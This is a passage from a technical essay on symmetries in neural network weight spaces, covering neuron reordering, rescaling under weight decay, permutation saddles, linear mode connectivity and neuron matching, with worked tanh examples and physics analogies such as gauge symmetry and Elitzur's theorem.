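Although the copies all compute the same function, averaging the weights of two copies generally gives a network that computes a different one. The average of (2, 1; 4, 3) and (4, 3; 2, 1) is (3, 2; 3, 2), which computes 4·tanh(3x). At x = 0.1 this is about 1.17, while the original function gives 1.34. If we average (2, 1; 4, 3) with the copy that has all signs reversed, every weight is zero and so is the output, just as the average of √2 and −√2 is 0, the top of the hump.

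We can avoid the problem by choosing one representative of each family, for example the copy with 0 < w₁ < w₂. The chosen representatives form a fundamental domain like those in ChaosBook. Hecht-Nielsen described the reordering symmetry in 1990. According to *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025), he also proved that a minimal search set exists, in which no two weight settings are copies of each other.

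### Does the same function imply a copy?

For tanh networks, "computes this function" and "is a copy of this weight setting" usually describe the same set of states. Chen and co-authors studied the sign flips in 1993, and work from the same period showed that, under known conditions, two tanh networks that compute the same function can differ only by reordering and sign flips.

This is not true of every network. Many networks use the activation function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number doesn't change the function, so these networks also have a continuous symmetry. But rescaling and reordering don't account for all the ways to write a function. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a single neuron that outputs ReLU(wx +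 b). If w = 0, it outputs zero for every x whether b is 0 or −1, but no rescaling turns 0 into −1.

Many more weight settings give the same outputs only on the training examples. Zhao, Walters and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Symmetries in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, construct such settings for a network that has more hidden neurons than there are examples. They change one neuron, then adjust the outgoing weights of as many others as there are examples to keep the output on each example the same. If the only example is x = 0.1, we can replace tanh(2x) + 3·tanh(4x) with tanh(3x) + 2.75·tanh(4x), since both equal about 1.34 at that point. As x grows, however, the first function approaches 4 and the second approaches 3.75. Their automated search also found changes of this kind in pretrained transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. Two settings with equal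 training loss may therefore compute different functions and so not be copies of each other.

### Random starting weights pick the copy

Reordering neurons and flipping signs only rearrange the weights or change their signs, so they preserve distances. As Liu notes in *A General Topological Symmetry Index for Critical Orbits* (2026), this makes them symmetries of gradient descent as well as of the loss. If two training runs use the same examples in the same order and one starts from a reordered copy of the other's weights, their weights remain reordered copies of each other at every step.

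Programmers usually draw the starting weights of a layer independently from one distribution that is symmetric around zero. All reorderings and sign flips of the starting weights are then equally likely, and so are all copies of the end state. The random starting weights and any randomness during training determine which copy a run reaches.

This fails if two neurons start with identical weights, because they then receive identical updates and remain identical (Xie and Smidt, 2025, *A Tale of Two Symmetries*). If the target is tanh(2x) + 3·tanh(4x) and training starts at (3, 2; 3, 2), the two neurons together can only compute what a single neuron could. For inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1, the best function they can reach is about 3.93·tanh(3.45x). The square-root program gets stuck in the same way when its estimate is exactly 0, but here the error is at most about 0.04, so the failure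 is easy to overlook.

### Rescaling and weight decay

Rescaling doesn't preserve distances, so the weight settings it connects are not copies of each other. Liang and Montúfar studied an example, the loss ½(uv − y)², whose minima form the curve uv = 2 when y = 2. In continuous time, gradient descent on this loss keeps u² − v² constant. Zhao and colleagues report the same law for ReLU networks, where the difference between the squared sizes of a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights stays constant.

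This conserved difference determines where a run stops. A run from (1, 1) ends at about (1.41, 1.41). Doubling u and halving v changes the start to (2, 0.5), but that run ends at about (2.15, 0.93), not at the rescaled end point (2.83, 0.71). Unlike copies, the two end points also differ in stability. The stiffness across the valley is u² + v², which is 4 at the first end point and about 5.5 at the second.

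Weight decay is a common addition to training that pulls all weights slightly towards zero. In this example it adds (κ/2)(u² + v²) to the loss, where κ sets its strength. Reordering and sign flips don't affect the sum of squares, so they remain exact symmetries. Rescaling does affect it, so weight decay breaks the rescaling symmetry explicitly. The difference u² − v² now shrinks as e^(−2κt), and the whole valley drains into two points,

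u = v = √(2 − κ) and u = v = −√(2 − κ).

For small κ these are close to √2 and −√2, the two answers of Flint's program. The drift along the valley is slow. At κ = 0.001, the difference takes about 350 time units to halve, while the product uv is nearly correct after one or two. The end states can therefore look like a continuous family in short runs, although longer runs point to only two, much as on the slightly tilted Mexican hat.

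Finite steps have a similar but weaker effect. Without weight decay, each step of size η multiplies u² − v² by 1 − η²(uv − 2)², so large steps also balance the weights as long as the error is nonzero. When weight decay is strong enough that κ exceeds 2, the two remaining minima merge at zero, as in a reversed pitchfork bifurcation. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2024 proof by Ziyin that, for a broad class of symmetries including reordering, strong weight decay or noise favors weights that the symmetry leaves unchanged, such as two identical neurons.

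Transformers have larger continuous symmetries. Their attention layers use two matrices, called query and key, to compute how strongly each position in a text should draw on every other position. Only the product of the two matrices matters, so one can multiply the first by any invertible matrix and cancel the effect in the second. If the query and key matrices have 64 columns, this symmetry has 4,096 adjustable numbers. Weight decay reduces it to rotations and reflections, which preserve the sum of the squared weights, but these still have 2,016 adjustable numbers. An attention layer usually has several heads, each with its own query and key matrices, and one can reorder the heads like neurons.

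### Saddles between the copies

Identical neurons also affect the loss landscape between the copies. The gradient at a point must have every symmetry that the point has, so if two neurons are identical, the gradient changes them equally. A setting with the lowest loss among all those in which the two neurons are identical is therefore a critical point of the full loss, where the gradient is zero. Xie and Smidt use this rule, known in physics as the principle of symmetric criticality, to explain why a minimum of a smaller network reappears as a critical point of a larger one.

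The rule doesn't determine what kind of critical point it is. For (x² − 2)² + (y² − 2)², swapping x and y leaves the diagonal in place, and the diagonal contains both a minimum at (√2, √2) and a local maximum at (0, 0). In the two-neuron example, the critical point 3.93·tanh(3.45x) is a saddle. It has the lowest loss of all settings with identical neurons, but moving their incoming weights slightly apart lowers the loss.

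Any continuous path from (2, 1; 4, 3) to (4, 3; 2, 1) must reach an error at least as high as this saddle's. Since w₁ starts smaller than w₂ and ends larger, the two must be equal somewhere along the path. There the network computes a function that a single neuron could compute, and the best single neuron has a mean squared error of about 0.0006. Halfway along the straight line between the two settings, the network computes 4·tanh(3x), which has about twenty times that error.

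In *Weight-space symmetry in deep networks gives rise to permutation saddles*, Brea and colleagues (2019) studied such crossing points in larger networks and found that they lie on flat plateaus. In the two-neuron case, once the incoming weights are equal, outgoing weight can move from one neuron to the other without changing the loss, as long as the total stays at 3.93. They also proved that paths of constant loss connect all the crossing points in a layer. In a network trained to recognize handwritten digits, the loss at the crossing point decreased as the network grew. They suggest that these flat regions could cause some of the slow phases in training.

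Adding a spare neuron removes the barrier. Suppose we add a third neuron with outgoing weight zero to the example. Its incoming weight has no effect, so we can move it to 2 and then gradually transfer the outgoing weight 1 from the first neuron to the third. The first neuron is now spare, so we can move its incoming weight to 4 and transfer the outgoing weight 3 from the second neuron to it. In the same way, we can then transfer tanh(2x) from the third neuron to the second. The first two neurons are now swapped, and the network has computed exactly the same function throughout. Zhao and colleagues cite a general proof by Şimşek and co-authors (2021) that in a tanh network with no redundant neurons, adding one neuron per layer joins all the copies into a single connected set.

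The spare neuron affects how many end states there are to count, although the network computes the same function either way. Without the spare neuron, the eight copies are separate minima, and noise has to push the weights over a barrier to move them from one to another. With it, the minima form flat valleys along which noise can move the weights freely, as on the Mexican hat.

Gradient descent cannot cross the set of identical neurons when that set has one dimension less than the whole space and so divides it in two, as 0 divides the number line in the square-root problem. Xie and Smidt explain that this does no harm in an ordinary network, because the two halves are mirror images and contain the same functions. But engineers sometimes tie weights together to build in a known symmetry of the data, and the halves can then contain different functions. A run that starts in the wrong half may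 never reach the best solution. In Xie and Smidt's experiments, removing the constraint sometimes solved the problem.

### Minima with less symmetry than the target

Some end states of training are poor, and symmetry multiplies those too. *Analytic Study of Families of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (Arjevani and Field, 2021) analyzes a network with d inputs and d hidden ReLU neurons. The network has to reproduce a target network of the same size in which each neuron responds to a different input, so the target output is ReLU(x₁) + … + ReLU(x_d). The inputs are drawn independently from the same bell curve.

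Reordering the inputs does not change the target or the distribution of the examples, so it leaves a trained network's loss unchanged, although it can change the function the network computes. Combining the d! input orders with the d! neuron orders gives (d!)² symmetries. Reordering the neurons and inputs in the same way leaves the perfect solution unchanged, so its stabilizer has d! members and the solution has (d!)²/d! = d! copies.

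There are also spurious minima, from which gradient descent cannot escape although their loss is not the lowest possible. In one type, all neurons but one nearly match the target, and the odd one has a weight close to −1 where the target has 1. Fewer reorderings leave this arrangement in place, so it has more copies. For d of at least 9, Arjevani and Field prove that the following minima exist, apart from the freedom to rescale each neuron:

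| Minimum | Copies | Copies for d = 10 | Loss for large d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect match | d! | 3.6 million | 0 |
| One odd neuron | d!·d | 36 million | about 0.30/d |
| Two odd neurons | d!·d(d−1)/2 | 163 million | about 0.59/d |
| Three odd neurons | d!·d(d−1)(d−2)/6 | 435 million | about 0.89/d |

The copies in the second row compute d different functions, one for each input the odd neuron can belong to, and each function appears in d! neuron orders. These copies count as d end states if we treat only reordered neurons as equivalent, and as one if we treat reordered inputs as equivalent too. Someone who cares only about average error would have no reason to distinguish the d functions, but someone who needs the right response to one particular input would have one.

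Arjevani and Field sum up the pattern as "Spurious minima break the symmetry of global minima," but this is only a tendency. They describe an exception in which every neuron points roughly the wrong way. This minimum has the same symmetry and number of copies as the perfect solution, but its loss approaches 0.18 as d grows. Their earlier *On the Principle of Least Symmetry Breaking in Shallow ReLU Models* (2019) reports similar patterns in experiments with other activation functions, slightly larger networks and a few additional layers.

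Copies always have the same curvature. For large d, the spurious minima also have approximately the same curvatures as the perfect solution, even though they aren't copies of it, so it would be hard to tell a good end state from a bad one by inspecting only its immediate surroundings. The number of copies doesn't determine how often training ends at each type, although Arjevani and Field suggest it as a rough guide. With a common method of choosing the starting weights, their runs ended more often at the types whose loss shrinks as d grows, and they don't know why.

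The number of attractors also changes with the size of the network. In their analysis, the points with one odd neuron change from saddles to minima at d ≈ 5.71, between five and six neurons. In later work that Liu summarizes, Arjevani and Field proved that adding neurons beyond the number in the target can turn spurious minima back into saddles, so that they are no longer end states, even though the extra neurons allow more reorderings.

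### Finding critical points from symmetry alone

Arjevani and Field had to construct each family of minima, whereas Liu's index can prove that a family of critical points exists without locating it. The square-root objective shows the idea. Its slope is negative at −3 and positive at 3, so between those points it must cross zero upward one more time than downward. It crosses downward at 0, so upward crossings must outnumber downward ones by two in the rest of the interval. The sign symmetry pairs these other crossings, so there is at least one pair of copies, here √2 and −√2.

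Liu extends this kind of counting to many dimensions and larger symmetry groups. The index lists symmetry types, each with a whole number. If a type's number is not zero, the region contains a critical point with at least that much symmetry. The number is a net count, so critical points can cancel each other, and it doesn't show whether a critical point is a minimum or a saddle.

One of Liu's examples has four inputs and four neurons with a smooth version of ReLU, plus a penalty that keeps the weights from growing too large. Reordering neurons and inputs gives 24 × 24 = 576 symmetries. The calculation starts from a critical point where all 16 weights are about 0.264 and the loss curves downwards in 12 directions and upwards in 4. The index, computed from these curvatures alone, shows that critical points of six other symmetry types exist. One is the type of the target network, whose stabilizer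 has 24 members, so critical points of this type come in families of 576/24 = 24 copies.

Liu calls this example and the others, including a transformer with a single attention head, toy models. The theory requires a symmetry group without unlimited directions, so it excludes the rescaling of ReLU neurons and the invertible matrices in attention, whose factors can grow indefinitely. Liu leaves open whether the theory could cover them through a suitable slice or quotient.

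## Whether separately trained networks are reordered copies of one solution

In practice, people start each training run from new random weights and shuffle the examples differently, so two runs need not end at exact copies of one solution. The runs usually reach about the same loss, but their final weights look unrelated. The networks might still be nearly the same solution with the neurons in a different order, in which case an astronomical number of end states would count as one. Or they might be different solutions with similar losses.

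### Barriers on a straight line

Researchers usually test this by blending the weights of two trained networks, A and B. They compute the loss at (1 − λ)A + λB as λ goes from 0 to 1, which traces a straight line from A to B. The loss barrier is the highest loss on this line minus the average loss of A and B. If the barrier is close to zero, the two networks have linear mode connectivity, where a "mode" is a minimum that training found.

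For the square-root objective, the straight line from √2 to −√2 crosses the hump, so the barrier is 4. On the Mexican hat, (x² + y² − 2)², the straight line from (√2, 0) to (−√2, 0) has the same barrier, but a path around the circular valley connects the two points without any rise. In 2018, two research groups found similar curved low-loss paths between trained neural networks. The two points on the hat are exact copies of each other, so a high barrier on the straight line doesn't show that two solutions differ.

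Low barriers between solutions A and B and between B and C also don't guarantee a low barrier between A and C. Two points 10 degrees apart on the circle have a barrier of only about 0.0002, but eighteen such steps lead to the opposite point, and the barrier between it and the starting point is 4. A copy of a copy, however, is still a copy of the original, because applying one symmetry after another gives another symmetry. Low barriers alone therefore may not sort solutions into separate families.

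### The one-basin conjecture

Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, conjectured that most solutions found by stochastic gradient descent can have their neurons reordered so that the solutions all lie in one basin, with no barrier between any two of them. Stochastic gradient descent is the standard training method, which estimates the slope from a small random batch of examples at each step. The conjecture covers only networks above some width (the number of neurons per layer).

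The researchers left out the rescaling of ReLU neurons because training tends to favor one particular scaling but no particular order of the neurons. They also redefined the barrier by subtracting, at each point on the path between two networks, the average of the two end losses weighted by the point's position. If the loss changes evenly from 0.1 at one end to 0.3 at the other, this gives a barrier of zero, whereas the usual definition gives 0.1.

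They trained more than 3,000 networks and first measured barriers without any reordering. For networks with a single layer of 1,024 neurons, the barrier was 0.02 on handwritten digits (MNIST) but 0.80 on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. In these shallow networks, the barrier grew with width at first, then shrank. Deeper networks had higher barriers. Two deep image classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-18, had barriers between 0.84 and 0.99 on all four main datasets.

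There are too many ways to order the neurons to try them all, so Entezari and colleagues compared the barriers between separately trained networks with those between randomly reordered versions of a single trained network. The barriers were similar across widths, depths and datasets. We would expect this if separate runs produced reordered copies of one solution, but unrelated solutions could also have barriers of that size. They proved the conjecture only for wide, untrained networks with one hidden layer and random weights.

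*Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) separates several versions of the claim. In the weak version, each pair of networks has some reordering that removes the barrier between them. A strong version gives each network one fixed order that works with all the others at once, which is closer to a single basin. The formal conjecture of 2021 requires one reordered version of network A to connect to every other network without reordering those networks. Any two of them would then already be joined by two straight segments that meet at the reordered A.

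*Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proves that in linear networks, which have no activation function, curved paths connect all zero-loss settings if the weight matrices are square and invertible and neurons can be reordered. Inserting an invertible matrix and its inverse between two layers leaves the network's output unchanged. The invertible matrices form two separate pieces, one with positive and one with negative determinant, and swapping two neurons leads from one piece to the other. The product loss ½(uv − 2)² has only one neuron between u and v, so there is nothing to swap, and its two branches of minima stay disconnected.

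### Matching the neurons

Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, developed fast ways to find a good order. A network with three hidden layers of 512 neurons has about 10³⁴⁹⁸ orders, so their main method, weight matching, improves one layer at a time:

1. Keep network A fixed and start with B's neurons in their present order.
2. Pick a hidden layer. For every pairing of a neuron in A with a neuron in B, multiply the corresponding incoming and outgoing weights and add up the products. The sum is a measure of how well the two neurons agree.
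3. Find the one-to-one pairing of all neurons in the layer that has the largest total. Fast exact algorithms exist for this step.
4. Put B's neurons in that order, and rearrange the weights of the next layer to fit.
5. Continue with another layer, and go around again until no layer changes.

The method has to revisit layers because reordering one layer changes how its neighbors' weights line up. It always stops, but it may not find the best order, and finding the best order for a deep network is computationally intractable in general.

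The network tanh(2x) + 3·tanh(4x) from the previous section has weights (2, 1; 4, 3). If a second run ends at (4.1, 2.9; 1.9, 1.1), the products of corresponding weights add up to 22 in the current order and 30 after a swap, so the method swaps the two neurons. At x = 0.1, the original network gives 1.337. Averaging the two networks' weights gives a network whose output is 1.336 with the swap and 1.16 without it.

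Ainsworth and colleagues also tried pairing neurons that respond similarly to the training examples, and a slower method that adjusts the order to reduce the loss of the average network. On handwritten digits, all three methods removed the barrier. On ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, they reduced it by at most 67 percent. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of small photographs, ResNet-20 and VGG-16 networks of standard width kept a barrier after weight matching, but sufficiently wide ones did not. ResNet-20 had to be 32 times the standard width.

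The researchers listed several limits. They could not find barrier-free lines early in training. They constructed a pair of solutions that no reordering connects, although ordinary training would not produce it. A failed search also proves little, because a suitable order may exist among the many that nobody tried. They considered the conjecture practically impossible to disprove for any realistically wide network.

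Even successful matching doesn't show that separately trained networks are copies. If one network were a reordered copy of the other, perfect matching would make them identical, and every blend would be the same network. But on handwritten digits, the blend had a lower test loss than either original network, so the two were different. In another experiment, Ainsworth and colleagues trained two networks on different mixtures of CIFAR-100, one mostly on examples from the first 50 classes and the other mostly on examples from the rest. After matching, a blend again had a lower test loss than both, though not a higher accuracy.

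Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026), in *BUMP*, measured this difference between matched networks more closely. They trained 100 ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10 at each of three widths and matched them in 50 pairs. At 16 times the standard width, moving a tenth of the way from one network towards its matched partner raised test accuracy by 0.18 percentage points on average. Moving towards a random point at the same distance had almost no effect, and moving towards the partner without matching lowered accuracy by 0.07 points. The partner's weights therefore contain something useful that the first network's weights lack. At the standard width and twice that width, the barriers remained large even after matching, as they had in *Git Re-Basin* four years earlier.

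It's still unclear whether these narrow networks really differ or the search for a matching order fails. Averaging itself may cause some of the remaining barrier. Jordan and co-authors showed in 2022 that neuron activity varies less in an averaged network, and that rescaling it lowers the barrier. Theory covers mainly shallow networks. In *Analyzing the Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity*, Zhan, Li and Wu studied two-layer networks that learn to imitate another network. They found that as width increases, the barrier after matching falls, rises and then falls again, a pattern called double descent.

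### Transformers need more than reordering

In transformers, reordering accounts for only part of the barrier. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, trained small image transformers from four random starts on each of two datasets, and two small GPT-2-type language models on a collection of books. Each model had six layers and eight attention heads. Besides matching neurons and heads, they rotated the residual stream, the list of numbers that every layer reads and adds to. Rotating this list requires matching changes to all the weights that read from it and write to it.

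They began with weight matching and then trained the reorderings and the rotation to lower the loss of blends near the midpoint. These changes left the function of each original network exactly as it was. The barriers on test data were:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Books |
|---|---|---|---|
| No matching | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Matching neurons by their responses | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Weight matching | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
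| Trained matching, reordering only | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Trained matching with rotation | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

The last step changed almost nothing except the rotation. In the image transformers the residual stream has 256 dimensions, so the rotation has 32,640 free parameters, and training adjusted them to make the blend work. A zero barrier then shows that the loss stays flat along a straight line between A and some equivalent version of B, but not that A and B compute the same function.

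The rotated versions are also not strictly copies. Theus and colleagues trained their networks with Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size of each weight separately. Reordering neurons is still a symmetry of this training, but a general rotation isn't, because it mixes weights that have separate step sizes. Rotating the starting weights doesn't change the initial function, but it can change the function that training produces.

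### Wide networks may not need matching

Many researchers assumed that width helps because a wider layer offers more orders to choose from. Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, tested this by averaging wide networks without matching them at all. Their simple layered networks (MLPs) and VGG-11 networks were 16 times the standard width, and their ResNet-20 networks 32 times. At the midpoint, the barriers were small:

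| Network and data | Without matching | After weight matching |
|---|---|---|
| MLP, handwritten digits | 0.013 | −0.003 |
| MLP, pictures of clothing | 0.056 | 0.155 |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 0.066 | 0.177 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 0.087 | 0.173 |

The results varied a lot between pairs, so the table doesn't show that matching lowers accuracy. But randomly shuffling the neurons before averaging didn't lower accuracy much either, which would be strange if averaging worked only because similar neurons lined up.

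Ito and colleagues attribute the result to a lack of interference. Suppose networks A and B each have two ReLU neurons. A uses only the first, with incoming weight 2 and outgoing weight 3, and B uses only the second, with weights 1 and 6. Both compute 6x for positive x. Averaging the networks halves each of these weights, so each neuron contributes a quarter of its original output, and the averaged network computes 1.5x + 1.5x = 3x, which is half the average of the two outputs. The same happens if A and B compute different functions, as long as they use different neurons.

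In a real network both solutions use all the neurons, but in wide layers their weights can act in nearly separate directions. With L layers, the averaged network then computes the sum of the two outputs divided by 2ᴸ. Dividing all class scores by the same number doesn't change which is highest, so accuracy is unaffected, but it makes the network less confident, which raises the loss. Ito and colleagues therefore multiplied the scores by a constant, which they set using a fifth of the test data, before measuring the barriers in the table. Without this correction, the loss barrier did not disappear.

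The effect also depends on training. Ito and colleagues report that it disappears with weaker weight decay, because the weight matrices then fill more directions and the solutions interfere. Their experiments used fairly simple image datasets. The usual view is still the one in *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026), that the straight path between two networks' raw weights typically crosses a high loss barrier, but often does not after accounting for symmetries. But if an averaged network can run two different solutions side by side, a low barrier is weak evidence that they are one solution.

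### Symmetries that survive on the data

Engineers can remove the reordering symmetry, for example by fixing some of each neuron's weights at values that differ from neuron to neuron. Swapping two neurons then generally changes the function. One would expect separate runs to put the same feature in the same neuron, so that their networks can be averaged without first matching their neurons. Such averaging works in some cases but not in others.

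In *Beyond Structural Symmetries*, Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026) explain the failures by considering only the inputs that a layer actually receives. If one neuron is connected only to the first of two inputs and another only to the second, they are generally not interchangeable. But if the two inputs are always equal in the data, either neuron can produce the other's output with the same weight, so the symmetry holds in practice. Similarly, a neuron that is not connected to one pixel of an image may recover that pixel's brightness from neighboring pixels.

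Now let the second input always be a tenth of the first, x₁. Both neurons can still compute the same functions on the data, but the second needs weights ten times as large. Suppose the network needs the features tanh(2x₁) and tanh(4x₁), one from each neuron. The incoming weights are 4 and 20 if the second neuron computes tanh(2x₁), and 2 and 40 if it computes tanh(4x₁). The sums of squares are 416 and 1,604, so weight decay favors the first arrangement in every run.

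Bürgin and colleagues call neurons identifiable when training assigns features to them consistently in this way. They measure the strength of this preference by how much larger the weights must be if the features are reassigned, so identifiability can be a matter of degree. Their theory treats one layer at a time and assumes that the layer's inputs lie in a flat subspace with fewer dimensions than there are inputs, though they report similar results when they relax that assumption. Two networks with identical architectures can have different effective symmetries if they receive different data, so breaking the symmetry in the architecture doesn't guarantee a single end state.

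### Connected but still separate

A flat path between two solutions does not necessarily merge them into one attractor. Noise moves the state freely along the valley of the Mexican hat, but Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025), in *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, found that noisy training tends not to follow flat paths between networks. They connected separately trained image classifiers by curved paths on which the loss stayed low, and the valley around the path became steadily narrower away from the ends.

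In a narrow valley, noise often carries the state up the walls, and the slopes there push it back to the floor. If the valley widens in one direction, these pushes also have a small component in that direction, so the state drifts towards the wider part. For a valley whose walls have stiffness g(y) at position y, the density of states in the long run is proportional to 1/√g(y). This corresponds to an effective potential of (D/2)·ln g(y), where D is again the strength of the noise. (Di Carlo and colleagues give twice this value because they omit a factor of ½ when taking the slope.)

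The effect is weak in one dimension but multiplies across many. If the walls become 20 percent stiffer in each of 100 directions, the density falls by a factor of about 9,000. Lowering the noise slows the drift but doesn't change this factor, whereas the wait for crossing a hump grows exponentially as the noise falls. Reordered copies are equally stiff, so noise doesn't make any of them more likely than another. Rescaling changes the stiffness, and on the curve uv = 2 the drift is towards the balanced points, as it is with weight decay.

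To observe the drift in a real network, Di Carlo and colleagues placed networks partway along a path and resumed training. Every 15 steps, they moved the weights back to the nearest point on the path. The networks returned to the nearer end, even where the loss rose slightly on the way. They returned faster with smaller batches of examples or a larger step size, both of which make training noisier.

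The researchers also trained pairs of ResNet-20 networks that shared the first part of their training and then saw the examples in different orders. Later splits gave lower loss barriers on the straight line between the final networks. As the split moved later, the barrier disappeared before the rise in stiffness did, so some pairs had a flat line between them that noisy training would still tend to avoid. By the standard of the earlier section on noise, a low barrier is therefore not enough to count two solutions as one attractor, because it also matters whether training would ever move between them. The researchers tested only two kinds of path that they knew how to find, and others might be easier to cross.

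### Equal loss, different behavior

If two networks are exact reordered copies, they give the same output for every possible input. A low barrier between two networks shows only that blends of the two also have low loss on the data used for the test. Two networks can have equal loss even when their blends have much higher loss, as the narrow ResNet-20 networks illustrate.

Networks with the same test accuracy can compute different functions. The wide networks in *BUMP* classified about 94.5 percent of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images correctly, which leaves about 550 errors. There are about 10⁹²³ ways to choose which 550 images a network gets wrong. Separately trained networks share many errors, but accuracy alone doesn't show how many. Networks with equal training loss can also compute different functions, like the two tanh networks that agreed only at x = 0.1.

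Two solutions can be connected by a path of zero training loss and still give different outputs on new inputs. Suppose a model computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ describes an object's shape and x₂ its color, and shape and color always agree in the training data. The correct output is their common value, so every pair of weights with w₁ + w₂ = 1 has zero loss. The solution (1, 0) uses only shape, and (0, 1) uses only color. The loss is zero all along the straight line between them, so there is no barrier. But for an object with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the first solution outputs 1 and the second outputs 0.

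Swapping the two weights is a symmetry of training on these data, so the two solutions are copies of each other in the same sense as the square roots. But the swap changes the function, so it is not a parameter symmetry. Arjevani and Field's reordered inputs were a similar case. The guarantee of identical outputs therefore applies to copies related by a parameter symmetry, not to every family of matching attractors.

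Experiments on language have found differences of this kind between networks with similar loss. Juneja and co-authors (2022) fine-tuned an existing language model, training it further to classify text, and found that the resulting classifiers fell into groups with high barriers between them. On test sentences designed to reveal shortcuts, one group relied mostly on which words appeared, while another used cues from sentence structure. *Git Re-Basin* cites this work as evidence that even fine-tuned networks are not always linearly connected. Di Carlo and colleagues cite it for the finding that networks in the same basin tend to generalize alike.

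Lubana and co-authors (2023) studied image classifiers that could use either the object itself or an added cue that gave away its class. Networks with similarly low loss could depend on different cues. They argue that if no straight low-loss line connects two networks, even after allowing for symmetries, the networks rely on different features. However, networks that rely on different features can still be connected by such a line, as in the model with two weights, where the two solutions use different cues and have no barrier between them.

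A curved low-loss path between two networks is even weaker evidence that they are reordered copies of one solution. Baturin (2026), in *From Approximation Rates to Loss-Landscape Barrier Decay in Shallow ReLU Networks*, considers networks with one hidden layer of m neurons, n ≥ 2 inputs, bounded incoming weights and a penalty on the outgoing ones. Any two nearly optimal weight settings are joined by a path along which the loss rises by at most a constant times m^(−1/(n+1)). The two settings don't have to come from training or resemble each other, so in a wide enough network of this kind, even solutions that respond very differently to new inputs have a nearly flat path between them.

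## When the surroundings tell matching states apart

The model that uses only shape and the one that uses only color match on their training data but differ on other objects. Similarly, whether the two square roots of two match depends on how another program uses them. A program that squares the estimate to compute an area gets 2 from either root, while one that adds 1 to the estimate gets about 2.41 from √2 and −0.41 from −√2. The square-root program has the same symmetry in both cases, but only the second calculation depends on the sign.

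Some matching states are one state described in two ways, so no surroundings could tell them apart. A mountain can be 1,000 meters above sea level and 800 meters above the valley floor, and changing the reference point doesn't move it. Physicists call this kind of freedom in a theory gauge redundancy. The roots √2 and −√2, however, are two distinct states, since a computer stores them with different sign bits, which a debugger can read.

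### Changing one part and leaving the rest alone

Galileo asked his readers to imagine doing experiments in a closed cabin on a ship, first while the ship is at rest and then while it moves at a steady speed. They can't tell from anything inside the cabin whether the ship is moving, but they can by looking out of the window. The change of speed is a symmetry of the cabin, even though a moving ship and a ship at rest are different situations.

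Greaves and Wallace (2011), in *Empirical consequences of symmetries*, turn this into a general test. Let s be the state of a subsystem, e the state of its surroundings, and s∗e the state of the whole. Applying a symmetry g to both parts gives gs∗ge, which they regard as another description of the same state. Applying g to the subsystem alone gives gs∗e. If this is always another description of s∗e, they call g an interior symmetry, and it has no observable consequences. If gs∗e is a different state of the whole, the symmetry relates two situations that really differ, though no measurement inside the subsystem can show it.

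For the ship, only its velocity relative to the shore changes. The test assumes that the cabin is isolated, and Greaves and Wallace point out that a GPS tracker on board would spoil the experiment. Sometimes the surroundings also have to change to match the change inside. Michael Faraday sat in a metal cage with candles and electrometers and found no sign of the electric charge on its walls. Charging the walls raises the electric potential by the same amount everywhere inside. This shift is a symmetry of the interior, but it requires a change to the walls.

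Changing the sign of the square-root estimate isn't an interior symmetry in this strict sense, because a debugger could detect it. A weaker test requires only that the system's actual surroundings not respond to the change. The sign change passes if the surroundings are a program that only computes areas. Reordered copies of a neural network pass if the surroundings use only the network's outputs, but not if someone averages its weights with those of another network.

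The dynamics doesn't determine how many end states to count among the four minima of (x² − 2)² + (y² − 2)², but the weaker test can. If the surroundings respond only to the value of y, changing the sign of x makes no difference to them, so for them the four minima count as two end states. Greaves and Wallace use the same construction in their strict version, treating two symmetries of a subsystem as equivalent if they differ only by an interior symmetry. The observable symmetries therefore form a quotient of the full group.

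### Local symmetries and Elitzur's theorem

A global symmetry makes the same change everywhere, such as reversing every atom in a magnet, while a local symmetry allows a different change at each point. In the gauge theories of particle physics, local symmetries reflect a freedom in how we describe a system, and a theorem limits what they can do.

*Historical and other Remarks on Hidden Symmetries* explains the theorem using a grid whose links have the values 1 and −1. To see how such a model works, add an arrow at each point of the grid. An observer at point i records the arrow as sᵢ = 1 for up and −1 for down, but each observer has a private convention for which way is up. The link between neighbors i and j has a value σᵢⱼ, which is 1 if their conventions agree and −1 if they are opposite. The product

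sᵢ σᵢⱼ sⱼ

is then 1 when the arrows point the same way. If the observer at i changes convention, sᵢ and all the links at i change sign, but every such product stays the same. Suppose that the energy depends only on these products and on products of links around closed loops, which don't change either. Any observer can then switch conventions without affecting the energy, whatever the others do.

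Shmuel Elitzur proved in 1975 that a local gauge symmetry cannot break spontaneously. *Mean Field Approaches to Lattice Gauge Theories* (2025) states the theorem as a requirement that the average of any local quantity that depends on the gauge be zero. The average of sᵢ is zero because every arrangement can be paired with the one in which the observer at i uses the opposite convention. The two have the same energy, so they are equally likely, and their values of sᵢ cancel.

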